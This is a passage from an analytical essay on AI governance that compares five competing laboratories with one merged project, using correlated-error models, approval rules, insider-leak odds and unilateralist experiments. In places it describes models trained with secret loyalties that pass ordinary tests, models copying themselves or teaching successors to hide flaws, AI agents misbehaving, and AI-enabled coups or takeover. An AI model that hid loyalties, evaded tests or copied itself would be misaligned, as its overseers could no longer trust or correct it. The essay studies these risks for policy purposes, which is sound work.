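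Larger panels do little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models gave about two effective votes on similar tasks when answers were scored only as right or wrong. Other measures on the same answers gave between 2.3 and 6.5, so an effective number means little unless the reader knows what it measures. Human judges seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent judges on the same material, although this assumes the people were interchangeable.

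The most capable models may be the most alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three rival companies. Each judged 91% to 93% of one set of answers correctly, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that among AI agents in simulated financial markets, pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

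Some studies do find a benefit from using different developers' models. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI systems that label products for online shops, found that judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar quality. So a single project that asked its one model for several opinions would get less independent advice than several laboratories that each asked their own.

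Leading models do not always fail together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models over 62 tasks and found that the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models on that test, correlated at only 0.12, while the errors of a cluster of weaker models correlated at 0.90. The correlation depends on the task as well as the models.

Whether models all fail on the same question also depends on its format. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in two formats. In multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on the same ten. Deciding whether a model is safe to publish is more like the second format, because nobody provides a list of everything that might go wrong. Every AI reviewer could therefore miss the same danger.

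Most of these figures can't go directly into the formulas above, because they are correlations in whether answers are right or wrong, while r is the correlation between the underlying errors in people's estimates. At a 15.9% error rate, an underlying correlation of 0.5 produces a correlation of only 0.28 between yes-or-no decisions, and 0.75 produces 0.49. Chen warns that confusing the two can make the normal model look far worse than it is. If laboratories' yes-or-no mistakes correlated at about 0.4, the correct value of r would fall between the table's rows for 0.5 and 0.75.

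Forecasting studies measure something closer to r, because forecasters give numbers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprise makes everyone wrong in the same direction. But the gap suggests that laboratories would make more correlated decisions if their leaders relied on AI advice than if they relied on their own staff.

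### One chain of command and one body of evidence

Approvers inside a single project have even more in common. In the government project that Hastings-Woodhouse designed, technical teams report dangerous capabilities to the board, the internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team. All three would start from the same tests, run by the same people. If those tests missed a capability, the auditors and the risk team would probably miss it too, and the board would get reassuring reports from them and the technical teams, all based on the same mistake.

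Hastings-Woodhouse proposes limiting this by having separate teams pursue different approaches to alignment, separating the people who estimate risks from those who manage them, and letting technical staff register formal dissent anonymously. These measures would bring in different judgments, but the project's leaders would still control most of the budget and access to models. Having independently funded outsiders run some of the tests would also make the evidence more varied.

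Approvers can also be alike because the same person appointed them. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) considers an organisation in which one manager appoints many of the future managers. Whether that manager is good or bad affects the quality of a large part of the organisation, so quality varies more than it would if many managers each appointed one successor, though the average may be the same. In an AI project, a director who chose the safety officer, the chief auditor and the head of testing could give all three the same blind spot.

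Sah accepts that a centralised organisation might choose its leaders more carefully because more depends on them. But selection rules change slowly, and nobody can fully foresee which qualities an organisation will need. A larger number of independent leaders is more likely to include someone with the right qualities. For example, the leader of one AI laboratory might take a new danger seriously before the others do. That laboratory could warn everyone, but it could not stop the others from going ahead.

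Sah points out that communication between fallible people can contaminate their information as well as improve it. If the most senior approver speaks first, the others may adjust their views to match, turning three independent estimates into one. A project can reduce this risk by having each approver write down an estimate before they meet. They can then discuss their reasons, since pooling different evidence usually improves a judgment.

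AI agents could bring the correlation between judgments inside a project close to 1. If the agents all come from one model lineage, the same system might write the code, test the new model, summarise the results and advise each approver. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 judges. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three-company panel, at 91.5% against 93.3%. A project might therefore use a different developer's model to look for problems its own model missed, without giving it a deciding vote.

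### When one release lowers another laboratory's threshold

Laboratories can also act together because they respond to one another. Suppose a company thinks a model is too risky to release, but releases it anyway once a rival has done so. The company has lowered the standard that a release must meet, without changing its estimate of the danger. This is strategic dependence, and it can exist even if the companies' errors are independent.

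For example, suppose each of five laboratories will release a model only if its estimate is at least 0.5, half a typical error above zero. With independent errors, each has a 6.7% chance of releasing the bad model (V = −1), and there is a 29.2% chance that at least one does. If one releases it and the other four, having held back, then lower their thresholds to zero, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them follows. Someone who looked only at the releases might conclude that the laboratories had made the same mistake, when competition had caused any later release.

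Several companies' safety frameworks allow for this. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

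Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a rival's earlier release of a similar model could make Meta's own look acceptable. Anthropic's policy requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on arguments about other developers' actions.

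These clauses have a reasonable basis, since a company gains little safety by withholding a dangerous capability that is already freely available. But a company under commercial pressure has reason to conclude too easily that a capability is already available. Small additions can also add up, and a second release may give attackers a model that is cheaper or easier to alter. If each company compares itself with the least careful one, a single mistaken release can lead all the others to weaken their safeguards.

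Fear of a rival can have the same effect before the rival has done anything. A merger would remove this pressure between the merged laboratories, but not between them and foreign developers. A binding common standard could remove it without a merger. Neither would correct an error that the deciders share. To correct that, they need different evidence and different reviewers.

### The dispute over perplexity limits

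In late 2026 two leading laboratories openly disagreed about how to measure progress in AI. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki argued that tracking perplexity is key to understanding advances in AI, and published OpenAI's internal measurements even though they would help competitors see where the company stood.

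Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal, under which developers would commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a perplexity level he specifies, but does not know what they will be.

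Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's figures in return and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that the proposed measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing AI would need to offset them. The measure covers only pre-training, not reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems by rewarding good results.

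Some evidence suggests that leaving out the later stages of training matters. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how quickly open-weight models improved when the perplexity of the underlying pre-trained model stayed the same. The rate was about half that of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same holds, especially once a limit has pushed companies to concentrate on other methods.

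The companies also have different interests because their models divide text differently. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so comparing perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are. Developers could correct for this, for instance by measuring perplexity per character. But Anthropic's objections may reflect its commercial position as well as its view of the risks.

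Both companies want to avoid uncontrolled self-improvement by AI and to find shared ways of pacing development, but they disagree about measurement, which could make their errors less correlated. If one tracked perplexity and the other tested finished models, the second might catch a danger from reinforcement learning that the first missed. However, if each company controls its own releases, the first could still go ahead, so a second method protects the public only if someone who uses it can stop the release.

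If companies obeyed a common limit, fewer of them could exceed it alone. But if they all relied on perplexity, they would all miss a model that became dangerous in a way that perplexity didn't reflect. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements, which would matter most if they could fail for different reasons.

### How to estimate the correlation

Nobody appears to have measured the correlation between laboratories' judgments about dangerous models. Release decisions alone are not enough to estimate it, because laboratories mostly judge different models under different commercial pressures, and the effects that a withheld model would have had usually remain unknown. Measuring the correlation properly would require several laboratories to assess the same models separately and record numerical estimates of the danger before sharing them, and someone would also need to establish which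 estimates were right.

Researchers could arrange this by planting flaws in test models. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three found the objective, but the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models that year, which suggests that rivals can cooperate on such work. If the safety teams of several laboratories examined the same few hundred models, some with planted flaws and some without, researchers could see how often the teams missed the same flaws.

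Researchers would need many cases to estimate the correlation between laboratories' errors precisely. If two laboratories' errors on 20 models had a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, which covers most of the table. With 200 models it would narrow to between 0.39 and 0.60. Kohli similarly found that estimates of a panel's effective size became stable at about 200 items. Researchers would also have to record how often all the teams failed together, since Chen proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine this for three or more deciders.

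Researchers could separate shared error from strategic dependence by asking each laboratory how dangerous each model is and whether the laboratory would release it if a rival had already released something similar. If the release decision changed with the rival's behaviour while the danger estimate stayed the same, competition would be the cause. A single project could collect much of the same evidence by keeping the estimates its approvers wrote down before each meeting and checking them against what its models later did.

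## What one actor could do alone, and whether high stakes bring caution

A merger of AI laboratories would raise the harm that one person could do, but by very different amounts for different acts. Publishing a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon would do about as much harm whether the model came from one of five laboratories or from a single project. But an attempt to take over a country using a model would be much more dangerous if nobody else had one as good.

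The harm from each act depends on how far ahead the developer is, whether rivals could expose or counter the act, and whether anyone could undo it.

### Leaking weights

If two models are equally capable, leaking either one does about the same harm, whoever trained it, and nobody can recall the copies. Merging laboratories into one project raises the stakes of a leak only if the leaked model is more capable or the rest of the world is less ready for it.

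A leak would probably do more harm if the merged project pooled its members' chips and pulled ahead. If the leading laboratory is three months ahead of the next developer, a leak gives attackers a new capability about three months before they could have stolen it from anyone else. If a single project were 18 months ahead, attackers would get the capability 18 months early, and defenders would have that much less time to prepare. Defenders would be even less prepared if the project had kept its best models to itself. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to offer the rest of the world less access to advanced AI, because it would not have to compete for customers.

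Better security would keep most thieves out, but China is among the most capable and would have an even stronger reason to attack a single project. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think a merger is more likely to keep dangerous models from small groups than from China. If China did steal the weights, the project would lose the lead it might have been counting on to give it time for safety work.

### Deploying an unsafe model or using it internally

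A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so most of the harm from an unsafe deployment happens before the developer notices the problem. With five laboratories of equal size, a flaw in one laboratory's model affects about a fifth of users. If a merged project served everyone with one model, the same flaw would affect all of them. The project might also hesitate to withdraw the model, because hospitals and banks that relied on it would have nothing comparable to switch to.

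Competitors also help find flaws. Hadshar and Davidson point out that companies have an incentive to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Companies might also build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. A single project would have to arrange its own scrutiny, though it would have less reason to rush a release.

Outsiders find it harder to notice an unsafe model when its developer uses it internally. The danger is greatest when the model does AI research, because its flaws could carry over into its successors. In a merged project, all the research might depend on that one model. With several laboratories, the others would have separately trained models. Amodei argues that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. But the other laboratories' models protect people only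 if they are about as capable and do not share the flaw.

A developer can usually shut down a model that is still confined to the developer's computers, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. The harm would be much harder to undo if a model had copied itself elsewhere or taught its successor to hide the same flaw. A merger therefore raises the stakes of careless internal use more than those of a leak, but how much more depends on whether other laboratories' models would have helped.

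### Seizing power

A merger raises the stakes most for seizing power, because someone who wants to take over a country needs capabilities that the government and everyone else cannot match. A leaked model can do harm even if many people have better ones.

If five American laboratories had similar models, a chief executive who tried to seize power would face four other companies able to detect the attempt and help the government resist it. After a merger, no other American organisation would have a comparable model. If the attempt succeeded, it might be impossible to undo. Hadshar and Davidson worry that it could lead to a permanent dictatorship, and concentrated power is the main reason they tentatively think centralising Western development would do more harm than good.

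They first argue that a single project would take over its former competitors' share of the resources, while people outside it would lose the benefits of competition, which pushes companies to sell better products sooner and for less money. Both effects would widen the gap between the project and everyone else.

One reply is that the project's founders could limit its resources in advance. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting other companies adapt and sell the project's models, and restricting its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.

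The next premise is that fewer outsiders could expose wrongdoing. Rival laboratories employ people who would recognise a suspicious training method, and these laboratories gain customers if a competitor loses the public's trust. Hadshar and Davidson are particularly concerned about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve everyone's. Such a model could pass ordinary tests and later help that person take power.

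External evaluators could replace some of the scrutiny that rivals provide. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. A single project could also admit them, but its leaders might be able to dismiss an evaluator who found something embarrassing, which a company cannot do to its competitors.

The last premise is that a single project would have closer ties to the government than any of several laboratories would. Hadshar and Davidson expect this because the United States has only one President and officials can work closely with only a few projects. These ties would give the project access to resources other than AI and make the government less independent of the project it was supposed to oversee. Laws could limit the ties, but the project might then lose some of the help with security that makes a merger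 attractive.

Hadshar and Davidson accept that a well-designed project might concentrate power only a little. But they argue that all the proposed safeguards would be easier to abandon because they would be a matter of policy rather than competitive survival. A company that stops selling its best models loses customers to its rivals, whereas a single project that did the same would only be breaking a rule, and might by then be powerful enough to ignore whoever enforced it. They had not seen a plan nearly robust enough to prevent this.

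### Whether power would concentrate anyway

If one laboratory is going to dominate the others anyway, a merger adds less to the danger. This could happen if training runs become so expensive that only one developer can afford them, or if the first laboratory to automate AI research improves its models so quickly that nobody can catch up.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that rising costs would leave only one developer. If the revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of training it, two projects could share the revenue equally and both make a profit. Competition law also discourages monopolies. To stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, governments could require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. That rule would limit the leader's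 power, but more organisations could then leak weights.

Rivals provide less protection when AI progresses faster. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a similar system. Even a three-month lead could then be decisive, so having five laboratories instead of one would help only if the others or the government acted within those three months. If progress is slower, rivals have time to catch up and limit what the leader can do.

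The argument also depends on who runs the merged project. A government can watch a private company on its territory and take it over by force if it becomes too powerful. *AGI and World Government* therefore considers a private company the least likely kind of developer to become a world government. But if one did, the result could well be a dictatorship, because the chief executive might outwit the board or stop obeying it. A government project would have more legitimacy, but no higher domestic authority could take it over.

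Forethought prefers a project controlled by several democratic governments, because the others could object if one became authoritarian. It compares how many people each arrangement represents. Moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people increases the number 100-million-fold, while extending the coalition to all 8 billion people increases it only 80-fold. This comparison assumes that equal proportional increases matter equally, whatever the starting number, which someone outside the coalition might reasonably dispute.

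A coalition also has fewer outsiders able to restrain it. If a single government ran the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared its model weights. Forethought notes that such threats would be less likely if those countries belonged to the coalition. The coalition would rely on its members' vetoes instead of external checks, so it would be safer only if member governments were willing to use those vetoes.

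### AI-enabled coups

Someone who attempts a coup today needs the help of many other people, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. They identified three sources of danger: AI systems openly loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help someone seize power.

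A merger affects some of these dangers more than others. A head of state could demand openly loyal military AI from any supplier, so having several laboratories helps only if some of them refuse and the government cannot force them to comply. A merger matters more for secret loyalties, because it removes the rivals most likely to find them. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project could also keep exclusive access to its best systems more easily, since no competitor would push it to sell them.

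A single project could still reduce the number of attempts to seize power. Five laboratories have five chief executives who might try, and a careless laboratory might let an employee install a secret loyalty in a model. A single project with strict internal controls might prevent such attempts more reliably. But those controls would also have to bind the project's leaders, which they can't do if only the leaders can enforce them. Putting different people in charge of the computers, the training data and the tests would help, because a leader would then need several people's cooperation to train a model with a secret loyalty and hide it.

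People who think misalignment is likely may still prefer a single project. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, and they have not modelled how that risk compares with the risk from concentrated power. Someone who thought that competing laboratories had a 50% chance of losing control of AI, and that a merger would halve it, could reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship.

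### Stopping work alone

A laboratory can also act alone by stopping. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, is a recent example. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

This was a change from the summer, when Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training during a run of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited those pauses to the employees' statement on pacing AI development. One popular commentator welcomed the pauses but hoped companies would act before an incident next time.

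The November delay probably had little direct effect. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model predicts a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. That is about 5% to 7% of the six-week delay, though the forecasters think the model's estimate is slightly too low. The main reason is that Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research, so its staff could keep looking for better methods to use when the run began.

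Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

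Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than 14 days because the rule applies to each new AI model, but it is still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two.

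Other critics think the waiting period doesn't go far enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

These estimates leave out any influence on other companies. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread through competition for staff. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If the November delay persuaded OpenAI or Google to adopt similar security standards, it could matter much more than two or three days. Nobody has shown that it did, and Amodei has an interest in believing that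 the strategy works.

### Why a monopoly could slow down

Even a complete halt by one laboratory may delay progress only slightly if others continue. Suppose the leading laboratory stops all its research for D months, while its nearest competitor, L months behind, continues at the same speed. The next major capability is then delayed by D or L months, whichever is smaller. If the leader is three months ahead, a year-long halt delays the capability by only three months, and if the two laboratories are level, it causes no delay.

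One supporter of the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote in a comment published with it that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

MacAskill argues that a temporary monopoly would make slowing down possible. If the countries in an AGI project banned frontier training elsewhere on their territory, the project could stop to investigate a worrying result without being overtaken by another company there. Its lead over the next developer might be nine months instead of three weeks. By the formula above, a nine-month halt would then delay the next capability by the full nine months rather than by three weeks.

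A large lead makes slowing down possible but does not guarantee it. Hadshar and Davidson observe that pooling Western chips could speed up development and so increase the lead over China, leaving more time to pause later. But China might pool its own resources in response, and a merger could make the Western project more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also try to slow the project, perhaps by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to support a pause, even with a comfortable lead.

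The lead may also be too short. If Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, an American monopoly acting alone would have at most about a year before China caught up. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years and so would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

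Merging laboratories into a single project would make a justified halt much more useful but a mistaken one much more harmful. When one of five laboratories stops without good reason, the others continue and the public loses little. If the only project stops, new medicines and better defences against cyberattacks could arrive months later. The project could correct a mistaken halt by starting again, but that decision would carry high stakes too, because no competitor's experience could show whether continuing was safe.

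### The Lewis experiments

If people become more careful when more depends on them, that caution might partly offset the higher stakes per actor. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on this question with 1,518 participants in total, and three supplementary studies with 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges said what they would do in imagined situations. In others, members of the public played games for money.

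In each case, any member of a group could make a risky event happen. All the members wanted the same outcome but had different information about whether the event would help. Lewis and colleagues give a real example from biology. One team synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome. Other researchers might have held back because of the danger, but that could not prevent the publication.

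People tended to go ahead when their own information made the event look even slightly better than the alternative. They made too little allowance for what others might know, so they acted too often. They sometimes held back from an event that looked worthwhile because they did not want sole responsibility for a bad outcome, but the tendency to act too often was usually stronger. It was weaker when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

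Baldava's simulation of the fifth experiment in *Unilateralist* shows how the economic game works. A prize of either one cent or one dollar is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player gets a private hint about where it is and is told the probability that the hint is right, which ranges from 51% to 100%. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B.

A player whose hint points to B should insist on it only if the hint is reliable enough to outweigh the fact that nobody else has insisted. The reliability a player should require therefore rises with group size. In Baldava's approximation of real players, the reliability they require barely changes with group size. For a one-cent prize, players in a group of three require a reliability of 75.8% on average, and each extra player adds only 0.025 percentage points. Raising the prize to one dollar adds 4.4 points. Individual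 players vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 13.5 points.

The table gives the chance, calculated from those assumptions, that a group opens B when the prize is in A. Baldava chose the figures to approximate the data, so they illustrate the pattern that Lewis and colleagues describe but are not the experiment's results.

| Players | Reliability each should require | Wrong choice of B if all require it | Wrong choice of B, one-cent prize | Wrong choice of B, one-dollar prize |
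|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 19% | 21% | 16% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% | 32% | 25% |
| 50 | 97% | 6% | 97% | 93% |

With three players, the larger prize reduces wrong choices of B to slightly below the level for ideal players, though the group also misses more prizes that are in B. With fifty players, the larger prize makes almost no difference. People's ordinary caution is about right for a very small group, but they do not increase it nearly enough as the group grows.

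This gives some support to consolidation. A single project would have few leaders, and they would know that a great deal depended on them. Lewis and colleagues found less excess under those conditions. If dozens of developers could each publish a dangerous model, higher stakes would probably do much less to restrain the most optimistic one.

### Leaders with something to gain

The participants in the experiments all wanted the same outcome, but AI developers often don't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. When Karpf wrote, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Such a company has financial reasons to release its next model on time, whatever its chief executive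 believes about the risks.

A private reward can easily outweigh the extra caution that the experiments found. Suppose one person decides alone in the box game and receives a bonus worth half the prize for choosing B, whether or not B is right. That person does best by choosing B whenever the chance that it holds the prize is above 25%, compared with 50% without the bonus. Raising the prize from one cent to one dollar made players only 4.4 points more demanding in Baldava's approximation. The bonus calculation applies to the head of a single project or a company, and the reward could be political power or prestige instead of money.

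Merging competitors would remove one commercial reason to hurry, since no domestic rival could take the project's customers. It could also make responsibility clearer, because the head of the only project could not say, as the head of one company among five can, that somebody else would soon have released a similar model anyway. But a project that requires three approvals divides the blame among three people. If each feels less responsible, the project loses some of the caution that Lewis and colleagues observed, even though two more people can veto its decisions.

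The experiments are least reassuring about the risk that someone will seize power. A person who wants to rule a country does not share the public's goal, and if the attempt succeeds, nobody may be able to hold them responsible. Higher stakes make the attempt more attractive because they have more to gain. Safeguards against a coup therefore have to work even if the project's leader is not reluctant to attempt one.

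Fear of blame might also make a leader continue when stopping would be safer. If a single Western project halted for six months and China caught up, everyone would see the result and know who had made the decision, but if the halt prevented a disaster, the leader might never be able to prove it. A rule that set out in advance which test results required a halt would make an unsafe decision to continue less likely, because the leader would have to justify continuing.

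## A worked comparison of five laboratories and one project

Suppose five laboratories each have a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Publishing the weights of any of these models would do net harm, about equal in size to the typical error in people's estimates of the value of publishing (V = −1). A single calculation can compare the chance that somebody publishes a model before and after the laboratories merge, taking into account approval rules, correlation and insiders.

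The inputs are invented. Each decision-maker wants what is best for the public and votes to publish if they estimate the value of doing so to be above zero. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, so each of them misjudges this model 15.9% of the time. One person decides for each laboratory. The question comes up once, no outsider has a comparable model, and publishing a second time does no further harm.

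### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Publishes the bad model (V = −1) | Blocks an equally good one (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Five free laboratories | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Five laboratories that also need one regulator's approval | 9.2% | 15.9% |
| One project with one real decider | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| One project with three independent approvals | 0.4% | 40.4% |

The regulator judges the model once, and its answer binds all five laboratories. The bad model is published only if at least one laboratory wants to publish it (57.8%) and the regulator agrees (15.9%), so the chance of publication is 9.2%. That is lower than for a project with one real decider, because two people have to make the same mistake instead of one. The two arrangements block the good model about equally often. On these assumptions, a country choosing between an independent regulator and a merged project under one person's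 control would do better with the regulator.

This result depends on the regulator keeping its first answer for every laboratory. If it reviewed each application afresh, with an independent chance of error each time, the laboratories would have five chances to get a mistaken approval, and the bad model would be released 12.0% of the time.

A project that requires three independent approvals blocks many good models, so it does better than the regulated laboratories only if wrongly publishing a model is more than 2.8 times as bad as wrongly blocking one, assuming that good and bad models are equally common. A model that helps people make biological weapons would easily meet that condition, but one whose worst fault is giving bad tax advice might not. Sah and Stiglitz add that successive reviews delay the projects they approve, which is a serious disadvantage when competitors are close behind.

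### The break-even ratio

The break-even ratio is how many times worse a mistake by the single project must be to offset its lower chance of error. It equals the laboratories' chance of a wrongful release divided by the project's.

If five laboratories are each free to act alone, at least one of them is about 145 times as likely to act as a single project that needs three independent approvals. If everyone's judgments correlate at 0.5, it is only about 12 times as likely (41.4% versus 3.4%).

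If two of the three approvals are nominal, the project has one real decider and its chance of error is 15.9% whatever the correlation. The ratio is then 3.6 if the laboratories judge independently and 2.6 if their judgments correlate at 0.5.

The number of laboratories matters much less than whether the approvals are independent. With three independent approvals, the ratio would be 73 if there were two free laboratories instead of five, and 242 if there were twenty. Going from two laboratories to twenty roughly triples the ratio, while making two of the approvals nominal divides it by 40.

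Approvers may also review only some of the proposals they could veto. Suppose the second and third approvers each examine nine proposals in ten and approve the rest without review. The project's chance of error rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, and the break-even ratio falls from 145 to 62. If they each examine only half, the chance of error is 5.3% and the ratio is 11.

A project with three independent approvals has a break-even ratio of 23 when compared with the regulated laboratories, but the ratio falls to 0.6 if only one person really decides. In that case, the project is riskier than the laboratories even if its mistakes are no worse than theirs.

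When the stakes are about equal, as with publishing equally capable weights, a merger would pass the test against free laboratories even if the extra approvals were nominal. If the merged project had pulled far ahead, its mistake could well be four times as bad, and the merger would be worthwhile only if at least some of those approvals were real.

### Adding insiders

Suppose that each person able to copy the weights alone has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in any year, independently of everyone else. If five laboratories each have 20 such people, the total is 100, and the chance of at least one leak in a year is 9.5%. If a merged project cut the number to 40, the chance would be 3.9%. If the project instead grew or gave more staff access, and the number rose to 200, the chance would be 18.1%.

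The table combines these figures with one official decision a year about a bad model.

| Arrangement | Insiders | Official release | Insider leak | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five free laboratories | 100 | 57.8% | 9.5% | 61.9% |
| Five laboratories and a regulator | 100 | 9.2% | 9.5% | 17.8% |
| One project, one real decider | 40 | 15.9% | 3.9% | 19.2% |
| One project, three approvals | 40 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
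| One project, three approvals | 200 | 0.4% | 18.1% | 18.5% |

Once official approval is strict, insiders account for nearly all the remaining risk. In the project with 40 insiders, adding a fourth independent approver would lower the total risk only from 4.3% to 4.0%. Halving the number of insiders instead would lower it to 2.4%.

Insiders also lower the break-even ratio. Against five free laboratories, it falls from 145 to about 14 if the project has 40 insiders, and to 3.4 if it has 200. For leaks alone, the ratio with 40 insiders is only 2.4, so the project's security gain would disappear if a leak from it did 2.4 times as much harm as a leak from a laboratory.

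With 200 insiders, the project is slightly riskier than the regulated laboratories, although its official approvals are far stricter. This holds only if each insider's annual chance of leaking is above about 0.09%. At 0.01%, the project's total risk is 2.4% and the regulated laboratories' is 10.1%. Requiring two people to authorise any copying would remove most of the risk from insiders under every arrangement, and could be done without a merger.

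### Changing the other assumptions

The next table again leaves out insiders and changes one part of the comparison at a time. A careful decider publishes only if their estimate is above +1, and publishes the bad model 2.3% of the time. A reckless decider publishes unless their estimate is below −1, and publishes the bad model half the time.

| Change | Five free laboratories | Project with three approvals | Does the project become riskier? |
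|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 57.8% | 0.4% | No |
| Ten separate decisions about bad models | Almost 100% | 3.9% | No |
| Careful laboratories, reckless project | 10.9% | 12.5% | Yes |
| One free rival outside | 64.5% | 16.2% | No |
| Three free rivals outside | 74.9% | 40.7% | No |
| Three rivals outside, whom the merger makes reckless | 74.9% | 87.5% | Yes |
| Separate systems, each with a 5% risk of disaster; the project builds one | 22.6% | 5.0% | No |
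| The same, but the project builds six | 22.6% | 26.5% | Yes |

**Repeated decisions.** The project could face about 216 decisions about bad models before its total risk matched the risk that five free laboratories face from one. The formula assumes that nobody learns from earlier attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024) applies the same formula to groups of AI systems that might each cause a catastrophe, and calls it naive because developers who catch one failed attempt will watch for others. Laboratories might similarly become more careful after a near miss. But errors can also carry over from one decision to the next, as when three approvers keep relying on the same faulty test.

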